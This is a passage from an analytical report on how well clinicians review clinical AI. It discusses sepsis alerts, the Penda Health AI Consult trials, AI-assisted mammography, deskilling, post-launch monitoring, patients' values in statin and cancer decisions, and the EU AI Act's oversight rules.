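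Hospitals almost never compare a system with and without human review, because few would let unproven software treat people unchecked. Even comparisons of care with and without the software are unusual. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

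### Sepsis alerts

TREWS, an early-warning system from Johns Hopkins University, monitors hospital patients' records for signs of sepsis. When it raises an alert, a clinician can confirm that the patient probably has sepsis or dismiss the alert. In 2022, Adams, Henry and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

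Every patient in that comparison had the software, so the comparison measures the value of a prompt response, and it may overstate that value. Doctors confirm an alert quickly when the sepsis is obvious, and patients whose sepsis looks like something else tend to do worse anyway. The adjustment can correct for this difference only as far as the patients' records show it.

The comparison also leaves out the patients whom review is most likely to help. In a companion study, clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. Many of the other patients presumably didn't have sepsis, and dismissing their alerts spared them unnecessary antibiotics. But the analysis of deaths covers only patients who had sepsis, so every dismissal in it was a mistake. A hospital can't conclude from that analysis that clinicians should confirm more alerts.

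A sepsis model from Epic, the health-records supplier, shows the limits of review when the software is poor. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis in an external validation study, which tested it on patients from outside its development data. The model had no FDA clearance, and only the hospitals that used it were responsible for overseeing it.

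Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published that validation in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's score reached the alert level in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so a clinician would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The other 1,709 stays with sepsis would have produced no alert to review. Clinicians had already recognised many of the 843 cases themselves. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in good time, or about one in 38.

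Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Another Michigan study, published in 2024, suggested that part of the original model's apparent accuracy came from clinicians' own judgment. Its c-statistic was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection, so a doctor who treats the alert as independent evidence may be counting her own suspicion twice.

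A weak model can still help if staff respond to it well. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, researchers randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to have the Epic alert shown to doctors and pharmacists or hidden from them. Patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. This is good evidence for the alert and the response together, but the trial had no group in which the alert triggered antibiotics automatically.

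### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they work. A green tick means it found no concern, and a yellow bell means there is advice to read. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can then leave her decision unchanged. One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a possible heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

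*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared visits to clinical officers who had the AI tool with visits to officers who didn't, nearly 40,000 in all. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. About 39% of patients answered a follow-up call. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

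At first, officers often left their decisions unchanged after a red alert. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the proportion of visits in which the tool's final assessment of any part of the visit was still red. For officers without the tool, Penda ran the software silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Early on, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Penda then sped up the software, coached the officers who had it and told each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group.

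The reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7% once the coaching had begun. Only officers with the tool were coached, and the coaching may have made them more careful in general as well as better at using the tool. The study therefore shows the combined effect of the tool and an energetic management campaign. The raters also saw only the written record, so they may have mistaken better notes for better care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

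A randomised trial followed. It was independently funded, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral, a missed diagnosis and death.

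Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure in the AI group were 0.77 times those in the control group, but the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. This estimate is equivalent to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the control group.

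The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It was also too small to rule out rare harm. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the software. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

The panel also assessed 1,000 red alerts and what the officers did about them. It considered 92% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The table shows whether the panel thought each officer's response was clinically justified.

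| What the officer did with the advice | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Didn't follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Overriding yes-or-no advice improves accuracy only if most of the overrides are right. When officers rejected the advice altogether, the panel agreed with them only 8% of the time. The main problem here was that officers too often failed to use good advice.

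The panel may have been too harsh, since an officer might know that a patient can't afford a test or won't come back for the result. The table also doesn't show what happened to the 232 patients. Still, widespread rejection of good advice could help explain why Agweyu and colleagues found better written diagnoses and treatment plans with AI but no clear improvement in patients' health. Another possible reason is that treatment rarely failed in either group.

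### Mammograms read once or twice

Breast screening offers the best evidence from live care on different forms of review, because many European programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a system in which AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

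In the AI group, at least one radiologist read every mammogram and could reject the software's suggestions, but most women had no second radiologist to catch what the first might have missed. This arrangement cut the reading workload by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, since some tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include some that screening missed. In the final results, published in January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026).

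The trial doesn't establish the 12% cut that AusDoc's headline reports. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, so few that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly met that standard. The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Epocrates' *AI assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and that specificity, the proportion of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

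The trial changed the number of readers and gave them AI assistance at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. A programme that adopted the scores but didn't show radiologists the suspicious areas might do worse. Comparing the two groups also doesn't show how many cancers radiologists missed because they dismissed a correct suggestion.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing the software without human readers. Two radiologists and the AI read each mammogram independently, so the researchers could calculate what each combination of readers would have found. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high enough AI score sent a case to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

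| Who flagged the mammogram | Cancers found among 55,581 women |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| AI and one radiologist | 261 |
| AI and two radiologists | 269 |

The radiologists flagged 23 cancers that the AI hadn't, and the AI flagged 19 that they hadn't. Some of their errors may have differed partly because the radiologists couldn't see the AI's result and be influenced by it. People at the consensus conference chose which women to call back, so the study tested the AI as a reader and didn't test recalling women based on the AI's result alone.

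### Skill after the software is switched off

Review could get worse over time if clinicians who rely on software lose the ability to work without it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published the first prominent evidence of this from live care. They studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5).

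If the AI caused the fall, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier. But the study was observational, and the doctors' workload also changed. The centres performed another 734 colonoscopies with AI in the second period, which raised their total workload by about three-quarters, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The study also had no comparison centres without AI. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. Experienced doctors may instead have grown used to relying on the software to spot adenomas, and they might break that habit faster than they would regain a lost skill.

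Penda's results suggest the opposite. The proportion of visits in which the tool's *first* assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. Korom and colleagues think the officers learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned what to write to avoid a red assessment. Switching the tool off for some of them would have helped to show whether they had become better clinicians, but the study didn't do that.

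Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a trial design that accounts for how people's behaviour changes as they use algorithmic assistance. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of such assistance and found that only 51 dealt with these changes. Their design assigns some clinicians to have the software throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to start or stop on different, randomly chosen dates.

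Suppose that after three months, doctors in such a trial find adenomas in the following proportions of patients. The figures are invented.

| Doctors' experience of the software | Adenomas found |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 28% |
| Using it for the first time today | 34% |
| Have had it for three months | 32% |
| Had it for three months, without it today | 25% |

The immediate effect of the software is a gain of six percentage points (34 − 28). As doctors get used to it, they lose two of those points (32 − 34), which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect, leaving an overall gain of four points. The last row gives the skilling effect, a loss of three points (25 − 28) on days when the software is unavailable. An ordinary trial would measure only the overall gain, so the hospital would not know that its doctors had become worse at working alone or had started to benefit less from the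 software.

### Measuring review in one hospital

A hospital can learn a good deal about its reviewers without a randomised trial. For each decision in a sample, it can record the clinician's first judgement, the model's output and the final decision, and later check which were right. The next table shows the results for 1,000 invented yes-or-no decisions.

| First judgement | Model | Decisions | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
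|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 790 | 788 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Wrong | Right | 110 | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| | | 1,000 | 895 | 105 |

The clinicians' first judgements were right in 850 cases and their final decisions in 895, so the software appears to have helped them. The model alone was right in 900. The clinicians corrected 37 of its errors (35 + 2) but overrode 42 of its correct recommendations (2 + 40), so their review made the results slightly worse than the model's. A hospital that recorded only final decisions couldn't make either comparison.

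The same records can be split by patient group. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients belong to group B.

| Group | Patients | Model right | Repaired | Spoiled | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 730 | 33 | 24 | 739 (92%) |
| B | 200 | 170 | 4 | 18 | 156 (78%) |

Review helped group A and harmed group B, widening the gap in accuracy between them from about six percentage points in the model's output to 14 in the final decisions. The experiments on biased advice did not compare the gap before and after review, but a hospital could do so with its own data.

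The hardest part is finding out whether the clinician or the model was right. The hospital should follow patients' outcomes after overrides and after a random sample of the recommendations that clinicians accepted. In the first table, the clinicians accepted 63 of the model's 100 errors, and a hospital that followed up only overrides would miss all 63. The hospital might have an answer within days for suspected sepsis, but it would wait ten years for Helen's statin, so in her case it could more usefully ask a panel of doctors to judge whether the decision was reasonable.

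Recording a first judgement also changes what the hospital is measuring, because it takes time and a clinician may think less carefully if she knows the software's answer is coming. Penda's silent mode avoids this by recording the software's output for clinicians who can't see it. This gives a fair picture of unassisted care, but it doesn't show how a piece of advice changes an individual clinician's judgement.

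Hospitals can also plant test cases with known errors among a reviewer's ordinary work, as long as nobody can act on them for a real patient. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, the hospital can directly estimate that they repair 30% of errors, with an interval of about 19% to 44%. An agreement rate like the one in Utah's pilots can't provide that estimate. But planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones. Reviewers will easily catch a tenfold overdose, but that is weak evidence that they would notice a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

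### Monitoring after launch

Measuring a model's performance once isn't enough, because it can change even if nobody changes the model. At the University of Pennsylvania, software predicts which cancer patients are likely to die soon and prompts their doctors to discuss treatment wishes with them. Its predictions became seven percentage points less accurate during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money*. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, said the software failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. A routine technical check revealed the problem.

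*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking calibration, overrides, unnecessary follow-up tests and patients' outcomes, and checking them separately for different groups and types of equipment, because a system can get worse in one hospital while its overall accuracy remains stable. It also recommends that hospitals be able to suspend a system or return to an earlier version. Little tested guidance exists on how to do the tracking. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave little detail on which measures or statistical methods to use.

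Hospitals may not be doing much monitoring. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. The article doesn't name the review or link to it, so readers can't check how the 12 studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism.

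Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", which goes well beyond that finding. A paper about building and launching a model might not mention what the hospital did afterwards. Doctors at all 12 sites may also have kept reviewing individual recommendations, which is different from monitoring how the system performs. The finding does suggest that if those doctors kept noticing the same error, they may have had no established way to get it fixed.

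Cost is one likely reason. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked KFF Health News whether AI would be viable if it improved care but made that care 20% more expensive. In the same article, Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinics.

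## What the patient adds to the decision

Helen knows things about herself that are not in her record, and she may notice errors in it. She also knows how much she would mind taking a pill every day or living with the effects of a stroke, which her doctor can't learn from other patients' data.

### Correcting and completing the record

QRISK3 counts heart disease in a parent, sibling or child only if it began before the age of 60. Suppose Helen's record says that her father had a heart attack at 58, but it was her grandfather who had it. Her score is too high, and correcting the entry could bring it below the 10% threshold. The entry looks plausible, so her doctor has no reason to question it unless Helen hears it read out and objects. Someone then has to run the calculation again, because correcting the record doesn't withdraw the recommendation based on the old score.

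In a US survey that Bell and colleagues published in 2020, 21% of nearly 23,000 patients who had read their doctors' notes reported finding a mistake, and 42% of those who did considered it serious. The survey relied on the patients' own judgements, some of which may have been wrong.

Other facts never reach the record. Helen may have had muscle pain on a statin that another practice prescribed, or she may be unable to get time off work for blood tests. Neither changes her 12% risk, but both affect how likely the treatment is to work for her.

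Some patients also arrive with a diagnosis from a chatbot. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) reports a randomised study in which 2,345 people looked at photographs of skin problems and imagined having them. People who used an AI tool named the right condition 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who used web searches and other existing tools. But 62% of the AI group were confident about naming a condition, so many must have been confident and wrong. The AI group also had no better idea than the other group of what to do next.

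A fluent explanation easily persuades lay people of a wrong answer, so the doctor may have to talk the patient out of that answer as well as make the diagnosis. Xu, whose experiments measured this effect, told Columbia DBMI that health software should instead help patients arrive with what they have noticed, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. A patient who says that a mole has grown since March gives the doctor new evidence, whereas a chatbot's opinion of a photograph may only repeat what the clinic's own software has already found.

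### The threshold with Helen's own weights

The choice about a statin is a preference-sensitive decision, meaning a choice between reasonable options that depends on how the patient values their benefits and harms. NICE's threshold of 10% implies a ratio of treatment harm to benefit, C:B, of 1:9. Suppose Helen dislikes the idea of a daily pill and gives the harm twice as much weight. The ratio is then 2:9, and her threshold becomes

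t = 2 / (2 + 9) = 18%.

Helen's predicted risk is still 12%, but it now supports declining the statin. The table shows the result under different weights for 100 people with her risk.

| Harm : benefit | Threshold | Total benefit | Total harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 : 9 | 5% | 108 | 44 | Take the statin |
| 1 : 9 | 10% | 108 | 88 | Take the statin |
| 1.23 : 9 | 12% | 108 | 108 | Either |
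| 2 : 9 | 18% | 108 | 176 | Decline it |

Helen could reach a different answer from NICE without having unusual values. If she minds the harm over 23% more than the threshold assumes, she is better off without the drug.

If the software displays only "treat", Helen can't see any of this. She would get the same message if her risk were 40%, although declining would then make sense only if she gave the harm six times the weight NICE does. The message also combines a prediction with a judgement about what matters, and presents both as medical fact. If she refuses, she may seem to be ignoring her doctor's advice when she accepts the prediction and disagrees only about the weights.

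The problem is worse for a patient who minds taking a statin less than NICE assumes. If her risk is 8% and her threshold is 5%, she would want the statin, but the software recommends nothing. NICE tells doctors not to rule out a statin when risk is below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for one, but she has to know that the option exists before she can ask for it.

Helen's doctor should still check whether her weights depend on a factual mistake. Helen may fear muscle pain because she has heard that statins often cause it. In trials that the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled in 2022, 27.1% of people taking a statin reported muscle pain or weakness, but so did 26.6% of those taking a placebo. Learning this may change her mind. If she still doesn't want a daily pill, the disagreement is about values, and more evidence won't settle it.

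### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

In 2019, the ethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that treatment-ranking software threatens shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together in light of the patient's values. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. IBM sold its Watson Health data business in 2022, but her argument applies to any software that ranks treatments.

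*Ethics of medical AI*, by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, reproduces her description of the system. Oncologists at a New York cancer centre had trained it. It sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer coming back. Doctors could also look up side effects such as vomiting and anaemia.

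McDougall objected that the ranking put survival first for everyone, although some patients with a terminal illness would rather have comfort than more chemotherapy. She also thought that doctors and patients might take the top-ranked treatment as the right answer without realising that the ranking contained a value judgement. She didn't think it was enough to discuss the patient's values afterwards, because the patient would only be reacting to a list that was already ranked.

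In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that Watson only gives advice, and that the clinician and patient still decide. Doctors have always suggested some options before others, so if this threatens patients' autonomy, the threat predates the software. He also thought machine learning could account for patients' differing values better than overworked oncologists can. His remaining objection, that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning, matters less to a patient choosing a treatment.

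A doctor's advice, like the software's, can hide a value judgement. But a patient can ask her doctor why she prefers one treatment, and another doctor may prefer a different one, whereas the software applies the same priority to everyone. Advice can also strongly influence people who are free to reject it, as meaningless AI labels influenced the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments.

In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) denied predicting a technological disaster and said that medical AI brings both risks and opportunities. She wanted "value-flexible" software that would adapt its ranking to each patient's priorities. She and Di Nucci disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both think that software could use patients' values. Di Nucci's main worry is that using them might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

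Developers could avoid much of that by keeping the prediction separate from the patient's values. Helen's predicted risk stays at 12% whatever she wants, and she and her doctor can see how the weight she gives each outcome changes the threshold. This is harder in cancer care, where a patient may have to compare survival, nausea, fertility and time in hospital at once.

IBM promoted Watson partly on how often it agreed with oncologists. In an Indian study that Di Nucci and colleagues discuss, the experts' choice was among Watson's green or amber treatments in 96% of lung cancer cases and 81% of colon cancer cases. But Watson and the oncologists could agree on a treatment that the patient didn't want. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, instead propose measuring value-congruence, or how well a choice fits what the patient says matters to her. They borrow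 the measure from research on decision aids, which explain options to patients and help them choose.

### Measuring what patients want

Before software can use Helen's values, someone has to measure them. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) describe several methods in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*. The simplest is a rating scale, on which she might give life after a mild stroke a score out of ten. This is quick, but it doesn't involve uncertainty, which is a large part of most medical decisions.

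In the standard gamble, Helen chooses between ten years with the effects of a stroke and a gamble with a probability p of ten healthy years and a probability 1 − p of death. The researcher changes p until she has no preference. If p is then 0.9, life after a stroke has a value, or utility, of 0.9 for her, on a scale where death is 0 and good health is 1. In the time trade-off, she says how many healthy years she would consider as good as ten years after a stroke. An answer of nine years also gives a utility of 0.9.

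These methods take time, and people's answers can depend on how the researcher words the question, so analysts often use averages from population surveys. But Helen may not share the average preference, just as she may not share NICE's threshold.

Language models can also reflect other people's values. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers to help train InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no known disorder, and whose doctor is considering growth hormone. The boy may think two years of daily injections are worth it for a possible two centimetres, while the doctor and the insurer disagree. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same case and told it to answer as the doctor, the insurer or the parents. Patients who read a model's advice may not know whose viewpoint it reflects.

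*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* proposes labeling each model with the results of tests on cases where values matter. Such a label could show that a model tends to agree with insurers and disagree with patients. This would help a hospital choose a model, but it wouldn't tell a doctor what a particular patient wants.

### Trials of personalised decision aids

The best-tested aid that combines predictions with preferences is for people with severe knee osteoarthritis who are considering a knee replacement. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the aid at a clinic in Texas, and *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial there.

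All the patients received educational material about arthritis and its treatments. Those in the decision-aid group also rated how much pain relief they wanted, how ready they were to take time off to recover and how much surgical risk they would accept. They then got a report with their predicted chances of improvement and complications after surgery. The model that made the predictions was trained on data from more than 700,000 people who had had the operation.

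| | 2021: decision aid | 2021: education only | 2025: decision aid | 2025: education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 69 | 60 | 101 | 100 |
| Decision quality (out of 100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| Knee health at last follow-up (out of 100) | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| Consultation, in minutes | 27.1 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 22.5 |

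The decision-quality score came from patients' answers about whether they had been offered a choice, how much they had discussed the pros and cons, and whether anyone had asked what they wanted. This score clearly improved in both trials, but neither trial tested what patients had learned. The education-only group received neither the preference questions nor the predictions, so the trials can't show which of the two helped.

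In any one trial, the difference in surgery rates could be due to chance. When the trials are combined, 41 of 170 patients with the aid had surgery (24%), compared with 22 of 160 without it (14%), and a difference that large would be unlikely if the aid had no effect. One possible reason for the higher rate is that the report predicts the results of surgery but not of exercise, weight loss or other treatments. A patient who learns she has a 75% chance of improving after an operation can't compare that with her chance of improving without one.

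In the 2025 trial, 91% of patients with the aid got the treatment they had said they wanted, compared with 76% of those without it. Patients with the aid also had less regret six to nine months later. But the treatment a patient asks for may not fit her values, so this is not quite the test that Debrabander and Mertes propose.

The gain in knee health in the 2025 trial is suspiciously large. Extra operations can't explain it. Only about ten more patients in every hundred had surgery, so even if each of them had gone from the worst possible score to the best, the group's average would have risen by only ten points, not the 22.5 that separated the groups. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged and more likely to follow their treatment plans. But patients scored their own knees and knew which group they were in. The surgeons also knew, and one of them had helped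 to develop the tool. In the 2021 trial, patients with the aid improved by only 4.9 points more than the others.

Results elsewhere are less encouraging. Jayakumar and colleagues describe two trials in which another team gave knee patients an online aid and their surgeons a report with personalised predictions. Decisions were better in the first trial, mainly because patients knew more. The second showed no clear benefit for regret, satisfaction or quality of life, possibly because the clinics were too busy to use the tools properly. *An individualized decision aid for physicians and patients for total knee replacement* (Lange, Deckert and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned trial in which several hospitals would start using such an aid at different times, so that surgeons would not have to switch between using it for one patient and not for the next.

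Decision aids without a prediction for each patient have had mixed results too. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned surgeons in Denmark to use an aid during consultations about severe hip or knee arthritis (*Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*). Practically the same proportion of patients made high-quality decisions in the two groups (43% and 44%). *The Implementation of Shared Decision-Making Using Patient Decision Aid Tools* reports that in a US trial of 537 women with early breast cancer, an interactive website improved decisions more than a static one, although most women in both groups chose a treatment that matched their values.

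The effect of a decision aid may depend on how well doctors already involve their patients. In *Effect of a patient decision aid on shared decision making*, a trial of 86 people with thyroid cancer, every doctor first had five hours of training in shared decision-making. Observers who listened to recordings scored the consultations at 52 out of 100 with the aid and 54 without it. The aid may have added little because the doctors were already trained, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

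### Disclosure, refusal and a second look

Most people say they want to know when AI is involved in their care. Platt and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 US adults and reported in 2024 that more than 60% strongly agreed it was important to be told, while about 5% said it wasn't. A Dutch survey by Ongena and colleagues found that the public didn't support letting AI read screening mammograms without a radiologist.

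Whether patients must be told about the use of AI depends on where they live. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires healthcare providers to disclose that they use AI in a patient's treatment. Since 2025, California clinics have had to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The exemption makes sense if the review is careful, but if the provider only glances at the message, the patient gets neither a proper review nor a notice that AI wrote it.

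English law requires Helen's doctor to tell her about the important risks of a statin and the reasonable alternatives, whether or not software recommended it. It has no equally clear rule about telling her that the doctor used QRISK3. Telling her wouldn't give her much control either, since the practice had already searched her record before inviting her. She can refuse the assessment or the drug, but she can't easily stop the software from ranking her.

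The main objection to telling patients about decision support is that they might stop reading the notices, as doctors do with alerts. Decision support is now so common that patients could receive a notice at almost every appointment. A notice might also worry a patient who has no realistic alternative. A hospital could use notices to shift responsibility to patients by claiming that they had agreed to the software.

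But the objection applies mostly to notices that reveal only that AI is in use. Helen's doctor could instead tell her which facts the calculator used, that her result is 12% and that NICE recommends offering a statin from 10%. Helen could then correct the entry about her father or explain that she would rather not take a pill. This gives her some control even if she can't opt out of the software. Patients also need to know about a system before they can complain about it.

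A patient who distrusts a recommendation may want a person to reassess it. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK gives people a right to human intervention in some important decisions that software makes alone. That right wouldn't normally help Helen, because her doctor makes the decision. In a 2023 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A patient might argue that the same applies to a software recommendation if the doctor always follows the software, but the case didn't involve medicine.

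Some services give patients a way to reach a person. Legion's software in Utah must pass patients to a clinician if they ask. In English hospitals, a scheme called Martha's Rule lets patients and families request an urgent review by a different team if they are worried that a patient is getting worse. The scheme could help a patient whose sepsis the software has missed, though it isn't specific to AI.

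The value of a reassessment depends on the task. Another radiologist can look at the same X-ray and form her own opinion, preferably before she sees the software's result. Helen's doctor can only check the inputs, try another equation and consider what both equations leave out. A hospital that offers human reassessment also has to keep enough staff who can do the task without the software.

### Language, disability and time

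The knee trials included only people who spoke English or Spanish, and the educational material required about the reading level of a 12-year-old. The researchers in the 2021 trial didn't measure health literacy and acknowledged that some patients may not have understood everything. *A mixed methods systematic review of cancer treatment decision-making in vulnerable populations* describes a Malaysian trial of a prostate cancer booklet that was available in English, Malay and Chinese and also covered local diets and complementary medicine. Among the 60 men enrolled, knowledge scores rose from 9.2 to 11.3 out of 23 with the booklet and from 9.7 to 10.2 without it. Men who read the booklet in a language they knew still got fewer than half the answers right on average.

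Disabled patients may need a decision aid that works with a screen reader, an interpreter or simpler wording. They also have particular reason to want a say in how much weight each outcome gets. In Iezzoni and colleagues' 2021 survey of 714 US doctors, 82% said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. Many disabled people say this is not true of their own lives. A doctor who guesses a disabled patient's values, or software that uses a population average, may undervalue the years a treatment would give her.

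Consultations in the Danish trial took 3.9 minutes longer with the aid, or 78 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. A general practice appointment in England often lasts only about ten minutes. Patients can read some of the material at home. Some would rather let the doctor decide, so a default threshold is still useful.

Software could help doctors decide when to spend the extra time. If most patients weigh harm between half and twice as heavily as NICE does, their thresholds lie between about 5% and 18%. The software could mark predictions in that range to show that the patient's preferences may change the answer. Helen's 12% would be marked, so her doctor would know to ask what she wants before recommending anything.

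## Who is responsible, and what the law requires of review

If Helen declines the statin and has a heart attack five years later, her doctor can show that they discussed the risk and that Helen made the choice. Suppose instead that the software estimated her risk at 8%, and her doctor accepted the figure and didn't offer her the statin. The developer built the software, the practice installed it and the doctor relied on it, so each of them can blame the other two.

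Most laws on clinical software rely on a clinician to catch such errors. They differ in what developers and hospitals must do to make that possible, and several of the most detailed rules don't apply yet.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest ordinary requirements for "high-risk" systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most AI tools used in clinical care to count as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act covers how developers design these systems, and Article 26 covers how hospitals use them.

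The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text as of July 2026) requires a developer to make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively. The developer must enable reviewers to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Hospitals must also monitor the system, stop using it if they have reason to think it may be dangerous, and report serious incidents. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A patient may not discover a missed cancer until years later, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months could lose the evidence of what the software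 recommended.

Neither article specifies how many of a system's errors a reviewer must catch. Article 14 requires two people to check a result separately only when a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces. It has no such rule for mammograms, so a screening programme could replace two radiologists with one and still comply.

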